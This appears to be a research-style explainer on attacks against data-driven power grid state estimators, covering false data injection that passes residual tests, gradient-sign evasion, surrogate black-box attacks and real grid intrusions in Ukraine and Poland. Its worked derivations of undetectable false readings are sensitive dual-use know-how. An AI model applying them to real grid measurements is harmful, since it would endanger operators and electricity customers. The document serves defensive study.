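# Adversarial attacks on data-driven power system state estimation, and why training data quality matters

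## What does a state estimator do, and what changes when it is learned from data?

State estimation combines incomplete and slightly inaccurate meter readings from an electricity grid into a single consistent estimate of the voltages across it. Operators of high-voltage transmission grids have long done this with a physical model of the grid. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks on examples to do the same job. A trained neural network produces an estimate almost instantly and needs no grid model while it runs, which makes it attractive for local grids, where models and meters are poor. However, someone who can make small, well-chosen changes to its inputs can cause large errors in its estimate, and flaws in its training data can make this easier.

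A *bus* is a connection point in the grid, where lines, transformers, generators or customers' loads meet. Grid voltage alternates as a sine wave, so two numbers describe it at each bus, its magnitude and its phase angle. The phase angle is how far the wave runs ahead of or behind the wave at a chosen reference bus. The magnitudes and angles at all buses make up the *state*. A grid with n buses has 2n − 1 unknowns, because the reference angle is zero by definition. Every current and power flow can be calculated from the state and the electrical properties of the lines. Engineers usually give voltage magnitudes, currents and power flows per unit (p.u.), as fractions of a nominal value, so a bus at 1.02 p.u. is 2% above its nominal voltage.

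Hardly any operator measures the whole state directly. Most transmission readings arrive through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the telemetry system that collects voltage magnitudes and active and reactive power from substations. Active power does useful work, while reactive power flows back and forth between equipment and the grid and mainly affects voltage. According to He, Chai and colleagues in *Power System State Estimation using Conditional Generative Adversarial Network*, SCADA delivers about one sample every five seconds, while phasor measurement units (PMUs) deliver up to 60 a second. PMUs also measure phase angles, using a shared GPS clock, but they cost too much to install at every bus. In distribution grids, the lower-voltage networks that supply streets and buildings, operators mainly hope to use smart meters, which can report voltage, current and power about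 every fifteen minutes. Where there is no meter, operators use *pseudo-measurements*, such as a standard load profile or a forecast, which are far less accurate.

Grid operators use the state estimate to make decisions. In transmission, it feeds control, optimization and security analysis, the routine check of whether the grid could withstand the next failure. In distribution, it shows where voltage is outside the permitted band, in Europe normally within 10% of nominal, and where a line carries more current than its rating. The operator may respond by changing a transformer's tap position, switching capacitor banks or curtailing load. Section 14a of Germany's Energy Industry Act now requires distribution operators to control certain loads, such as heat pumps and private car chargers, when they detect congestion, as Oberließen (2025) explains in *Application of Synthetically Trained Neural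 State Estimation to Real-World Distribution Grids*. A wrong estimate can lead an operator to restrict customers' power for no reason or to miss an overloaded cable.

### From readings to state

The standard formulation relates the readings to the state:

z = h(x) + e

Here z is the list of measurements, x is the state, e is the measurement error, and h is the measurement function, which gives the readings that perfect meters would show if the grid were in state x. Physics supplies h. For the active power Pᵢ and reactive power Qᵢ injected at bus i, the alternating-current (AC) power-flow equations are:

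Pᵢ = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ)

Qᵢ = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ)

Vᵢ is the voltage magnitude at bus i, and θᵢⱼ = θᵢ − θⱼ is the difference between the phase angles at buses i and j. Gᵢⱼ and Bᵢⱼ are the real and imaginary parts (conductance and susceptance) of the (i, j) entry in the grid's admittance matrix, which describes how easily current passes between buses. The sum runs over every bus, including i, but the entries are zero for buses not directly connected to i.

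These equations run from state to readings, and the operator needs the reverse. The classical answer is *weighted least squares* (WLS), which searches for the state whose predicted readings lie closest to the real ones:

J(x) = Σᵢ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

σᵢ is the typical error (standard deviation) of meter i. Dividing by its square gives accurate meters more weight. If the errors are independent and follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution with known variances, the state that minimizes J is also the most likely state given the readings, as Azam, Vanin and colleagues (2026) show in *Hard-Constrained Probabilistic Factor Graph Neural Network for Distribution System State Estimation*. Because h is curved, no formula gives the minimum in one step. The usual algorithm starts from a guess, replaces h by its tangent at that point, solves the resulting linear problem, moves to the solution and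 repeats until the steps become negligible.

The method needs at least as many independent readings as unknowns, and preferably many more. Oberließen notes that textbooks often recommend more than two readings per unknown. This surplus, called redundancy, averages out noise and makes errors visible, because without it the estimator can fit whatever the meters report.

Transmission engineers often simplify h. They set all voltage magnitudes to 1 p.u., neglect line resistance and treat angle differences as small, so that sin θ ≈ θ. The power flowing from bus i to bus j is then (θᵢ − θⱼ)/Xᵢⱼ, where Xᵢⱼ is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current from magnetic effects. Engineers call this the direct-current (DC) approximation, although it still describes an AC grid. The measurement function becomes a matrix, h(x) = Hx, and the WLS estimate has a closed form:

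x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹ HᵀWz

W is the diagonal matrix of the weights 1/σᵢ². The approximation suits long transmission lines but works badly in distribution grids, where resistance is too large to neglect.

After finding x̂, the operator can check it using the *residuals*, the gaps between the real readings and those that the estimated state implies. J(x̂) is the sum of the squared residuals, with each residual measured in standard deviations of its meter's error. If the meters have only their ordinary Gaussian noise, J(x̂) follows a chi-square distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of readings minus the number of unknowns. The operator chooses an acceptable false alarm rate, such as 5%, looks up the matching limit and treats any larger value of J(x̂) as a sign of bad data. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based State Estimation in Power Distribution Systems*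 (Afrin and Ardakanian, 2023), the operator may respond to an alarm by using an earlier estimate, or by finding and removing the bad reading and estimating again.

### A grid with two buses

The smallest useful example has two buses and one line with a reactance of 0.1 p.u. Bus 1 is the reference, with angle zero, so in the DC approximation the only unknown is θ₂, the angle at bus 2. One meter reads the power flowing from bus 1 to bus 2, which is (0 − θ₂)/0.1 = −10θ₂. The other reads the power injected at bus 2, which is 10θ₂ and is negative when bus 2 consumes power. The measurement matrix H is therefore the column (−10, 10).

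Let the true angle be −0.1 rad, about −5.7 degrees. The true flow is then 1.00 and the true injection −1.00. Both meters have a typical error of 0.02, and they happen to read 1.02 and −0.98. Taken alone, the flow meter implies an angle of −0.102 and the injection meter −0.098. With equal weights, WLS gives

θ̂₂ = (−10 × 1.02 + 10 × (−0.98)) / 200 = −0.1

and the two errors cancel. They will not usually cancel so neatly, but averaging two meters always helps: the typical error of the estimate is about 0.0014 rad, against 0.002 for either meter alone.

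The estimate implies readings of 1.00 and −1.00, so each residual is 0.02, or one standard deviation of meter error, and the test statistic is 1 + 1 = 2. With two readings and one unknown, the test has one degree of freedom and a 5% limit of 3.84. The statistic is below this limit, so the test raises no alarm.

If the flow meter fails and reads 1.20 while the injection meter correctly reads −1.00, the estimate moves to −0.11 and the implied readings to 1.10 and −1.10. Both residuals are then 0.10, five times the meter error, and the statistic rises to 25 + 25 = 50.

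| Case | Readings (flow, injection) | Estimated angle (rad) | Residuals | Test statistic | Alarm (limit 3.84) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | 1.02, −0.98 | −0.100 | 0.02, 0.02 | 2 | No |
| Faulty flow meter | 1.20, −1.00 | −0.110 | 0.10, 0.10 | 50 | Yes |

WLS is sensitive to gross errors because it squares the residuals, which gives large errors a disproportionate influence. In the faulty case, one bad meter shifted the estimate by 0.01 rad, seven times its typical error. The test detects the fault but cannot identify the bad meter, since the two residuals are equal. The operator would need a third meter to do that. The test also misses smaller faults. If one meter is exact, the other can be wrong by up to about 0.055 p.u. before the statistic reaches the threshold of 3.84.

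More fundamentally, the statistic measures only how far the readings disagree with one another. In this grid, the flow and the injection must be equal and opposite. Any pair of readings that obeys this rule fits some angle perfectly and gives a statistic of zero, even if that angle is wrong. Readings that a single state could produce are called *consistent measurements*.

### Fitting the inverse from examples

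WLS solves a fresh optimization problem for every new set of readings. A *learned estimator* does the work in advance. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Power System Data-Driven State Estimation Adversarial Attack Method*, set out the idea simply: apart from noise, h turns states into readings, so some inverse function should turn readings back into states, and a neural network f can approximate that inverse from examples. Each example pairs a set of readings zᵢ with the state xᵢ that produced them. The state is the example's *label*, the answer that the network should give, and it usually comes from simulation. Training means adjusting the network's internal weights to reduce a loss function, commonly the mean squared error over N examples:

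L = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖f(zᵢ) − xᵢ‖²

The training program computes the loss on a small batch of examples, works out how a change in each weight would affect it, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. After training, estimating a state takes only a few matrix multiplications.

A learned estimator only approximately inverts the mapping from states to readings. When there are more readings than unknowns, noise ensures that no state reproduces the readings exactly, and when there are fewer, many states do. A network trained on squared error resolves the ambiguity by moving toward the average of the states that accompanied similar readings in its training examples. Where meters are missing, it fills the gap with what was typical in training. It can therefore work on a grid where plain WLS fails, but its estimates depend heavily on its training data.

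The two-bus grid is a small example of the same dependence. The simplest learned estimator there is a weighted sum, θ̂₂ = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, and WLS corresponds to the weights w₁ = −0.05 and w₂ = 0.05. If the training readings contain no noise, any weights with w₂ − w₁ = 0.1 fit them perfectly, including w₁ = −0.1 and w₂ = 0, which ignore the injection meter. The fit comes close to the WLS weights only if the training examples have realistic noise on both meters. A learned estimator has to get the physics and the meter accuracies from its examples, whereas in WLS the engineer writes them into the equations.

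A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a network will be accurate on new data, since a flexible enough network can nearly memorize those examples. *Overfitting* means learning the errors and chance patterns of the training sample along with the underlying relation. To guard against it, researchers keep part of the data out of training and report the error on this test set. Hou and colleagues, for example, simulated 10,000 operating conditions of the New England 39-bus system and divided them at random into training and test sets. That system is one of the IEEE test systems, published grid models that researchers use as common benchmarks and identify by their number of buses. Others in frequent use have 33 and 118 buses.

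Papers in this field often report the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average size of the errors, and the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error and gives more weight to large errors. If an estimator is off by 0.001 p.u. at nine buses and by 0.05 p.u. at a tenth, its MAE is 0.0059 p.u. and its RMSE is 0.0158 p.u. Readers can't tell from either number that a single bus accounts for nearly all of the error, and that bus may be the one that matters to the operator.

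Published scores should be read carefully for other reasons too. Hou and colleagues report an MAE of 0.0177 for voltage magnitude, but on rescaled data, where it amounts to 0.59% of the measurement range. He and colleagues report errors of less than 0.0012 p.u. for magnitude and 0.0053 rad for angle on the 118-bus system and a 2,746-bus model of the Polish grid. The two magnitude scores can't be compared because they are in different units. He and colleagues also assume in their basic setting that a PMU measures the voltage at every bus, so the network's task there is closer to cleaning up a noisy copy of the state than to inferring it from power readings, though they also test corrupted and missing inputs. An error of 0.0053 rad is not obviously small, since on the two-bus line it would shift the calculated flow by 0.053 p.u., more than 5% of the true value.

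The network also doesn't output residuals. To run the residual test, an operator must put the estimated state back through h, which requires the grid model that the network was supposed to make unnecessary. If the grid has no more readings than unknowns, the test has no degrees of freedom unless pseudo-measurements supply them. The output of a purely data-driven network is not constrained to obey the power-flow equations, which Azam and colleagues give as a reason for caution in safety-critical use.

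### Why operators might want one

Speed is the advantage proponents cite most often. In Oberließen's comparison on a model of a real German medium-voltage grid, the neural network took about 0.00007 seconds per estimate and a single WLS run took about 0.04 seconds. When WLS failed to converge and had to rerun with looser tolerances, the average total rose to between 0.4 and 1.2 seconds. Oberließen cautions that the network ran on heavily optimized software and the WLS program did not. Even 1.2 seconds is well within a five-second SCADA cycle or a fifteen-minute smart-meter interval, so the speedup matters little for a single estimate on a grid of this size. It matters more on very large networks, or when an operator wants thousands of estimates for different scenarios.

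A better argument for learning the estimator from data is that WLS has several problems on distribution grids. Afrin and Ardakanian point out that real-time meters are scarce beyond the substation, so unknowns outnumber readings. They also note that lines are short, with high resistance relative to their reactance, which can make the equations numerically unstable, and that most distribution operators lack an accurate electrical model of their network. Azam and colleagues add that the three phases often carry unequal loads, and that errors in load and solar forecasts do not follow the Gaussian distribution that WLS assumes. A neural network can take the few available readings as inputs and learn from examples to estimate the rest.

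Real distribution grids have no record of the true state at unmeasured buses, so developers generate training examples with a simulator, which needs a grid model. An estimator trained on simulated data therefore still requires one, but at the training stage instead of in the control room.

Oberließen's thesis is valuable because it also tests the network on measurements from the real grid, which few studies do. On simulated data with realistic noise, the network was clearly more accurate, with a mean voltage error of 0.06% against 0.21% for WLS. The gap was wider for phase angles, but the WLS program had trouble converging there, and Oberließen suggests that better pseudo-measurements might have helped. For the field data, Oberließen hid one metered bus at a time, trained the network without it and compared the estimate with the hidden meter's readings. The network lost its advantage in this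 test, keeping voltage errors under 0.5% about 90% of the time, while WLS did so in all but a few outlying cases. With extra noise added to the field data, the two were about equally accurate.

Twenty training runs produced networks that performed almost identically on simulated data. On the real measurements, however, the share of estimates within 0.5% differed between runs by nearly 30 percentage points at some buses. The measurements used for comparison were also uncertain. At one bus, the metered voltage was implausible given the direction of the power flow, and the network's estimate looked more believable even though it counted as wrong. Oberließen could check only voltage magnitudes against the field data, which contained no synchronized angles or line loadings.

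### Are learned estimators in use?

Public documents from 2025 and 2026 describe research, field tests and vendor pilots, but none shows a named operator routinely using a learned state estimator in its control room. Some operators may be using one unannounced, since utilities and vendors have little reason to publish the details of their control software.

The most detailed account from inside a control organization comes from ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine-learning tools that forecast battery charge and large flexible loads, and one in development that looks for anomalies in market prices. It also gives a longer list of potential uses, including predicting forced outages and locating the source of oscillations. Neither list includes state estimation. This fits the argument about distribution grids,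 because ERCOT runs a well-metered transmission system and has less to gain from replacing WLS.

In Europe, the need is greater and the work is further along. E.DSO (2025), the association of European distribution system operators, calls state estimation important for managing low-voltage networks and says operators still need to significantly develop their capability for active management. Marten, Dipp and colleagues (2025) at the Fraunhofer institute IEE in Germany reported in *AI-Based State Estimation with Focus on Distribution Grids with few Measurements* that they were testing neural estimators on two realistic low-voltage grids with artificially generated loads. The Austrian research funding agency FFG lists a project that would connect AI state estimation to a system that proposes grid control measures.

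There is also commercial interest in learned estimators. *Siemens* (2026), an entry in a collection of AI uses by Eurelectric, the European electricity industry association, describes a neural estimator for low-voltage grids. It needs only one real-time measurement in each secondary substation, the small station that feeds a neighborhood. The evidence is a proof of concept on real grid test data, with an RMSE below 0.2% and a largest error of about 1.5%. The entry's technical reference is a 2018 conference paper, so the idea has been available for eight years without a documented rollout.

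The closest thing to a claim of operational use is in an older paper, *Monitoring of Low-Voltage Grids Using Artificial Neural Networks*. Liu, Ringelstein and colleagues (2022) described a field test in a German suburban grid and wrote that the same method had already been "successfully used" to monitor medium-voltage grids. In the abstract, they do not name an operator or say whether anyone acted on the estimates. Hou and colleagues go further and say data-driven methods are widely applied in state estimation, but the examples they cite are research algorithms. By contrast, in a broader survey, *Graph Machine Learning*, Sadric, Pütz and colleagues (2026) reviewed nearly 800 papers on methods that treat the grid as a network of buses and lines, including methods for state estimation, and listed limited real-world deployment among the field's open problems.

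The obstacles ERCOT describes for its own projects apply just as much to learned estimators. They include staff training, computing infrastructure, security rules and the state of its data. ERCOT describes much of its accumulated data as "incomplete, inconsistent, dispersed, and difficult to access" and says that fixing this should be the top priority.

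## How can small changes to the measurements mislead a learned estimator?

The residual test checks whether the readings agree with one another, so it can't catch false readings that agree. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed how to construct such readings for WLS, a technique called *false data injection*. Learned estimators share this weakness, and a badly trained one can also turn a slight disagreement between readings into a large error, where WLS would average it away. An *evasion attack* exploits this sensitivity by altering the inputs of an already trained model.

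### Moving the WLS estimate without an alarm

Suppose an attacker wants to shift the estimated state by an error c. In the DC approximation, the attacker adds this vector to the readings:

a = Hc

It is the change that perfect meters would show if the grid's state really moved by c. The WLS formula turns the altered readings into

(HᵀWH)⁻¹ HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

because (HᵀWH)⁻¹ HᵀWH is the identity matrix, which leaves c as it is. The estimate has moved by exactly the chosen error. The new residuals are

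(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

and these are the old residuals. The altered readings therefore pass the test whenever the original ones did, however large c is.

In the two-bus grid, H is the column (−10, 10). To shift the angle by −0.02 rad, the attacker adds (0.2, −0.2), so the readings 1.02 and −0.98 become 1.22 and −1.18. The estimate is now

θ̂₂ = (−10 × 1.22 + 10 × (−1.18)) / 200 = −0.12

instead of −0.10. The implied readings are 1.20 and −1.20, both residuals are still 0.02, and the test statistic is still 2. The operator sees a line carrying 20% more power than it really does. By comparison, the faulty flow meter that read 0.20 too high moved the angle only half as far and raised the statistic to 50.

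The attacker has to control the right meters. In the two-bus grid, both entries of a are non-zero, so protecting either meter defeats the attack. If the attacker could add 0.2 only to the flow reading, the statistic would jump to 72. In general, each meter the attacker cannot control adds the condition that c must leave its reading unchanged. Liu and colleagues proved that, with m meters and n unknowns, controlling any m − n + 1 meters is enough, because the other meters impose only n − 1 conditions and some non-zero c satisfies them all.

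An attack can also succeed with fewer meters if they are the right ones. In simulations, controlling a random 30% of the meters allowed an attack about 60% of the time on the 300-bus test system and about 10% of the time on the 118-bus system. An attacker who could choose the weakest spot needed only four meters in any of the systems tested. Four can be enough because a bus at the end of a single line affects only four measurements, the power injection and the line flow at each end of that line.

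Under the full AC equations, the attacker adds h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂) to the readings instead of Hc. The state x̂ + c then fits the altered readings exactly as well as x̂ fitted the originals, so the statistic cannot rise. Unlike Hc, this change depends on the current state, which the attacker must know or estimate.

A learned estimator gives no protection against false readings that are perfectly consistent. If it has learned the relation between readings and states well, it will return the false state they describe. However, in *On Brittleness of Data-Driven Distribution System State Estimation to Targeted Attacks*, Afrin and Ardakanian (2024) found that a = Hc caused errors in a neural estimator for a distribution grid, but that these went in both directions and did not match the chosen c. Afrin and Ardakanian attribute this to the network having no information about H. That can't be the whole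 reason, since an accurate network would follow any truly consistent change with or without H. The linear approximation probably also contributed. It is poor in distribution grids, so the altered readings were not quite consistent, and the network was responding to inputs unlike any in its training data.

### Following the gradient

An evasion attack works on the trained model f directly. If x is the true state, the squared error of the estimate is

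E(z) = ‖f(z) − x‖²

The gradient of this error with respect to the input, written ∇E, contains one number per reading, which gives the rate at which the error grows as that reading rises. The attacker holds the model's weights fixed and uses this gradient to adjust the readings so that the error rises, whereas training uses gradients to adjust the weights so that the error falls on a fixed set of examples.

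The *perturbation budget* ε is the largest change allowed to any reading. The gradient-sign method spends all of it on every reading:

a = ε · sign(∇E)

The attacker adds ε to a reading if raising it increases the error, and subtracts ε if lowering it does. Only the sign of each gradient entry matters, because the limit ε applies to each reading separately and a smaller change would gain the attacker nothing.

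*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the gradient-sign method for image classifiers. Earlier researchers had already found that invisible changes to a photograph could make a network mislabel it, but finding those changes took a computationally intensive search. The gradient-sign method needs only one gradient calculation. On a standard collection of handwritten digits, one type of network misread about 1% of ordinary images but 89.4% of the altered ones. Each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which is visible but leaves the digits easy for people to read.

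Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to small changes in their inputs because they behave too much like linear functions, in which many small effects add up. As evidence, they attacked a simple linear classifier that told 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Their argument contradicted a common explanation at the time, which was that deep networks are vulnerable because they are extremely nonlinear.

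For a linear estimator, the worst case is easy to calculate. Its output is a weighted sum of the readings, so changing the readings by a changes the output by Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ. If no entry of a may exceed ε in size, the largest possible change is

ε Σᵢ |wᵢ|

The attacker causes the largest error by giving each change aᵢ the full size ε, with the same sign as the weight wᵢ to push the output up or the opposite sign to push it down. This error is therefore ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

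For small changes, a neural network behaves approximately like this, with its local slopes in place of the weights. Because the slopes vary from one set of readings to the next, attackers often take several small steps and recalculate the gradient after each. When the estimate is exactly right, the squared error is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the attacker can't use it to choose a direction. The attacker can instead choose a false state and change the readings to move the output toward it. Afrin and Ardakanian used this method to build an attack that aims for voltages that are too high or too low.

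### Two estimators that fit the same data

In the two-bus grid, consistent readings always have the form (p, −p), where p is the power flowing to bus 2, and the correct angle is −0.1p. Consider a balanced estimator with weights (−0.05, 0.05), the same as those of WLS, and a fragile estimator with weights (0.95, 1.05). For consistent readings, they give

Balanced: −0.05p + 0.05 × (−p) = −0.1p

Fragile: 0.95p + 1.05 × (−p) = −0.1p

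Both are exactly right for every possible state of the grid. Trained and tested on noise-free simulated data, both would get a perfect score.

If each reading can change by up to 0.02, the typical error of the meters, the balanced estimator's output can move by at most 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 rad, because its absolute weights sum to 0.1. The fragile estimator's absolute weights sum to 2, so its output can move by up to 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 rad, which is 40% of the size of the true angle, −0.1 rad.

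| Readings (flow, injection) | Change to the true readings | Balanced estimate (rad) | Fragile estimate (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00, −1.00 | None | −0.100 | −0.100 |
| 1.02, −1.02 | Consistent | −0.102 | −0.102 |
| 1.02, −0.98 | Inconsistent | −0.100 | −0.060 |
| 0.98, −1.02 | Inconsistent | −0.100 | −0.140 |

The estimators differ only in how they respond to disagreement between the meters. Any pair of readings splits into a consistent part (p, −p) and an inconsistent part (q, q), where q is half the sum of the two readings. A linear estimator multiplies p by w₁ − w₂ and q by w₁ + w₂. Fitting consistent training data fixes w₁ − w₂ at −0.1 but leaves w₁ + w₂ unrestricted, because q is zero in every example. The balanced estimator has w₁ + w₂ = 0, so it ignores q, while the fragile one has w₁ + w₂ = 2, so it adds 2q to its angle estimate.

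An operator with a grid model could catch this particular error, because the false angle of −0.14 rad implies a flow of 1.40, far from the reading of 0.98, and the residual test would raise an alarm. The readings themselves look ordinary, though, since WLS gives an angle of −0.10 rad and a statistic of 2 for the same pair.

The same freedom exists in larger grids. In the DC approximation, consistent readings from m meters vary in only n independent directions, one for each unknown angle. Training data that always obey the power-flow equations determine a linear model's response in at most those n directions and leave it undetermined in the other m − n. The 118-bus system that Liu and colleagues used has 490 meters and 117 unknown angles, so 373 directions are undetermined. Realistic meter noise in the training data helps determine the response in those directions.

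Under the AC equations, the consistent readings form a curved surface instead of a flat one, but training data on that surface still contain no information about the correct response away from it. Real data may not cover the whole surface either. Households tend to use power at the same times of day, so some physically possible combinations of loads may never occur in the training examples.

Goodfellow and colleagues found a comparable problem with images and concluded that models give reasonable outputs only in a very thin region around their training data. They gave a digit classifier 10,000 images of random noise, and for more than 98% of them it assigned a probability above one half to one digit. The classifier had been trained only on digits, so nothing in its training had determined its output for other images.

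### Why random noise does less harm

An estimator that copes with ordinary meter noise often can't cope with an attack of the same size. Both make the readings inconsistent, but random errors mostly cancel because some push the estimate up and others push it down. An attacker chooses the sign of each change so that they all push the estimate the same way.

For a linear estimator, independent errors with standard deviation σ move the output by a typical amount of

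σ √(Σᵢ wᵢ²)

whereas a crafted change of size σ on every reading moves it by σ Σᵢ |wᵢ|. If all m weights have the same size, the crafted change does √m times as much harm. That is the largest ratio possible, and it is smaller if a few readings dominate the estimate.

With two meters, the worst crafted change causes an error only about 1.4 times the typical error from noise of the same size. Ordinary noise of 0.02 gives the fragile estimator a typical error of 0.028 rad, compared with 0.04 rad for the worst crafted change, so an engineer who tested it on noisy readings would notice the problem. With 490 meters, the ratio can reach 22. If an estimator has 490 weights, each of size 0.01, meter noise of 0.02 would typically move its output by about 0.004 rad, which might seem acceptable, but a crafted change of the same size could move it by 0.098 rad. A good score on noisy test data is therefore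 weak evidence that a model with many inputs is robust to crafted changes.

Even WLS benefits less from extra meters under attack than under noise. In the two-bus grid, adding the second meter reduces the typical error from noise, but an attacker who can change both readings by 0.02 can still cause an error of 0.002 rad. With a hundred equally good meters, the noise error would fall to 0.0002 rad, while the worst error from an attack on all of them would remain 0.002 rad. This error is only as large as the real change in state that would shift the readings by the same amount, whereas the fragile estimator's worst error is twenty times larger.

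### What an attacker must know and control

*White-box* attackers know everything about the model, including its architecture and weights, so they can calculate its gradient. *Black-box* attackers do not know its internals. They usually train a *surrogate model*, which imitates the target, and calculate the surrogate's gradient instead. To train it, they need either examples of readings paired with states or the ability to submit readings to the real estimator and record its estimates.

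| Attack | Knowledge of the grid | Knowledge of the estimator | Access to readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| False data injection against WLS | Measurement function, including line data | Only that it uses WLS | Write access to a suitable set of meters |
| White-box evasion | None, unless the attack must also pass a residual test | Architecture and weights | Read and write access |
| Black-box evasion | None in principle | Paired examples or query access | Read and write access |

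A grid model is difficult to obtain. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that power companies usually keep their network configurations secret, although they warn that public sources reveal part of this information. Black-box evasion does not require a grid model, and Afrin (2023) argues in *On Adversarial Robustness of Data-Driven State Estimation Techniques* that it needs less because overwriting the data is sufficient. This understates the requirements of the thesis's own experiments, which assume that the attacker can read and write every sensor's data in real time and query the estimator.

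As far as Liu and Shu knew, *Adversarial False Data Injection Attack against Nonlinear AC State Estimation with ANN* (2019) was the first study of attacks on a neural AC estimator. It assumes that the attacker knows the grid, the neural network's weights and the alarm limit of the residual test. Liu and Shu describe this as a worst case that puts an upper bound on the damage and may not represent practical attacks. Their assumptions about the meters are more realistic. The attacker can alter only a limited number of meters, each by a limited amount, and every altered reading must stay within the range its equipment allows. Image attacks have no equivalent of the limit on the number of meters, since anyone who can alter a picture can alter all its pixels.

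Liu and Shu measured damage by the largest shift in any phase angle, because voltage magnitudes stay within such a narrow band that a large error in one would stand out. The attacker must also have the altered readings ready before the next estimate, and Liu and Shu note that one of their search methods may need seconds to minutes on larger grids. The gradient-sign method is much faster, but it does not by itself enforce limits such as the number of meters.

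Meter accuracy is the natural standard for whether a change to a grid measurement is small, whereas changes to images are usually judged by whether a person would notice them. Liu and Shu cite an allowed error of ±2% for power readings. An attack within that range cannot stand out in any single reading, but one several times larger might.

An untargeted attack aims for any error, while Afrin defines a targeted attack on an estimator as one that moves the output by at least a chosen amount in a chosen direction. The direction matters to the operator because, if every voltage appears too high, a control system may lower voltages that were already correct and leave customers with too little. Errors scattered in both directions are still harmful, but the attacker can't predict how the operator will respond to them.

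### Why attacks carry over between models

Black-box attacks rely on *transferability*, the tendency of an input crafted against one model to mislead another. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to the linear behavior of networks. An attack only has to push the input in roughly the direction that increases the target's error, and models trained on the same task tend to learn similar weights, so they share such directions. To test this, they crafted images against a deep network and gave them to a much simpler linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they predicted the same digit 84.6% of the time.

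For linear estimators, the condition is precise. If the surrogate has weights vᵢ and the target has weights wᵢ, the attack moves the target's output by

ε Σᵢ wᵢ sign(vᵢ)

A reading adds to the shift when its two weights have the same sign and subtracts from it when they have opposite signs.

The two-bus grid shows two ways this can fail. An attack crafted against the balanced estimator moves the fragile one by just 0.002 rad, because it changes the two readings consistently, while the fragile estimator is sensitive to disagreement between them. A surrogate with weights (−1.05, −0.95) also fits all consistent data exactly, but it responds to disagreement in the opposite direction from the fragile estimator. If the attacker lowers both readings by 0.02 to raise this surrogate's output by 0.04 rad, the fragile estimator's output falls by the same amount.

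An attacker who wants a higher angle needs to control the direction of the error, unlike one who wants any large error. Training data determine how a model responds to consistent readings, so independently trained models should agree on those. They may agree on inconsistent readings only as far as their training methods and noise happen to be similar. This may help explain why Afrin and Ardakanian's targeted attack mostly pushed voltages upward when it used the real model but scattered them in both directions when it used a surrogate.

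"Black-box" also covers very different levels of knowledge. In the same experiments, the surrogate had a different architecture from the target, but its training data came from the same simulated grid, with the same meters and load records. An outsider would first have to obtain comparable data, though an insider or a long-term intruder might find that easy.

### How realistic is such access?

Afrin names the utility's data center as the main point of attack, because it holds both the readings and the estimator, and considers a malicious employee or an intruder as the attacker. Afrin and Ardakanian concede that critics could call full knowledge of the model too strict a requirement for a real attack. Someone with this much access may also have simpler options, such as overwriting the estimate itself or sending commands to equipment. Afrin and Ardakanian do not discuss this objection, though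 well-documented attacks on power grids support it.

On December 23, 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes the intruders remotely opening circuit breakers, probably with stolen credentials. The alert relies largely on interviews with company staff because the investigators could not independently review the technical evidence. In 2021 the US government attributed the attack to Russian state actors.

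*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing center, E-ISAC, concludes that intruders caused the outages by using the control systems directly. They also wiped computers, which left operators unable to see parts of their systems, but this only delayed the restoration of power. The intruders appear to have had access for more than six months before the outages.

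Research on evasion often cites this attack. Liu and Shu, for example, mention it as a way an attacker might obtain a neural estimator's weights. The attack is good evidence that intruders can get deep into a distribution company and stay there for months, long enough to collect data for a surrogate model. However, neither investigation describes anyone falsifying measurements to mislead an estimator, so the attack is not evidence that this has happened.

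The attacks in Poland on December 29, 2025 reached equipment closer to the meters. Intruders damaged the controllers that link wind and solar farms to their distribution operators, and at least 30 farms lost communication, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national cyber incident response team. The farms kept generating and the grid remained stable. CERT Polska found that the intruders' access also put generation at risk, although losing all 30 farms would not have destabilized the Polish system at the time. The same day, security software blocked an attempt to destroy data at a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers.

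In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* described an attack on a second, smaller heat and power plant. The attack briefly stopped a steam turbine, but no customers lost heat or electricity. The intruder reached the plant from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that the distribution operator used to communicate with remote equipment. Such networks also connect substations to the operator's SCADA system, so the intruder was on the kind of network that carries measurements. As in Ukraine, the published findings describe sabotage and do not mention falsified measurements or an attack on a state estimator.

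These cases make partial access to measurement channels look realistic, at least for well-resourced attackers. They give much less support to the assumption that an attacker knows the estimator and can read and rewrite every measurement in real time. The lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring, because a false estimate is harder to recognize than a blackout or a wiped controller. Even the stopped turbine did not look like an attack at first, as maintenance was under way at the plant and its staff blamed a mistake by the contractor's engineers.

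## What have attack experiments on learned estimators shown?

In simulations, researchers have made learned estimators several times less accurate, and in one study thousands of times less accurate, by altering their inputs. The results vary widely because the studies attacked different estimators, allowed changes of different sizes and set different conditions for escaping detection.

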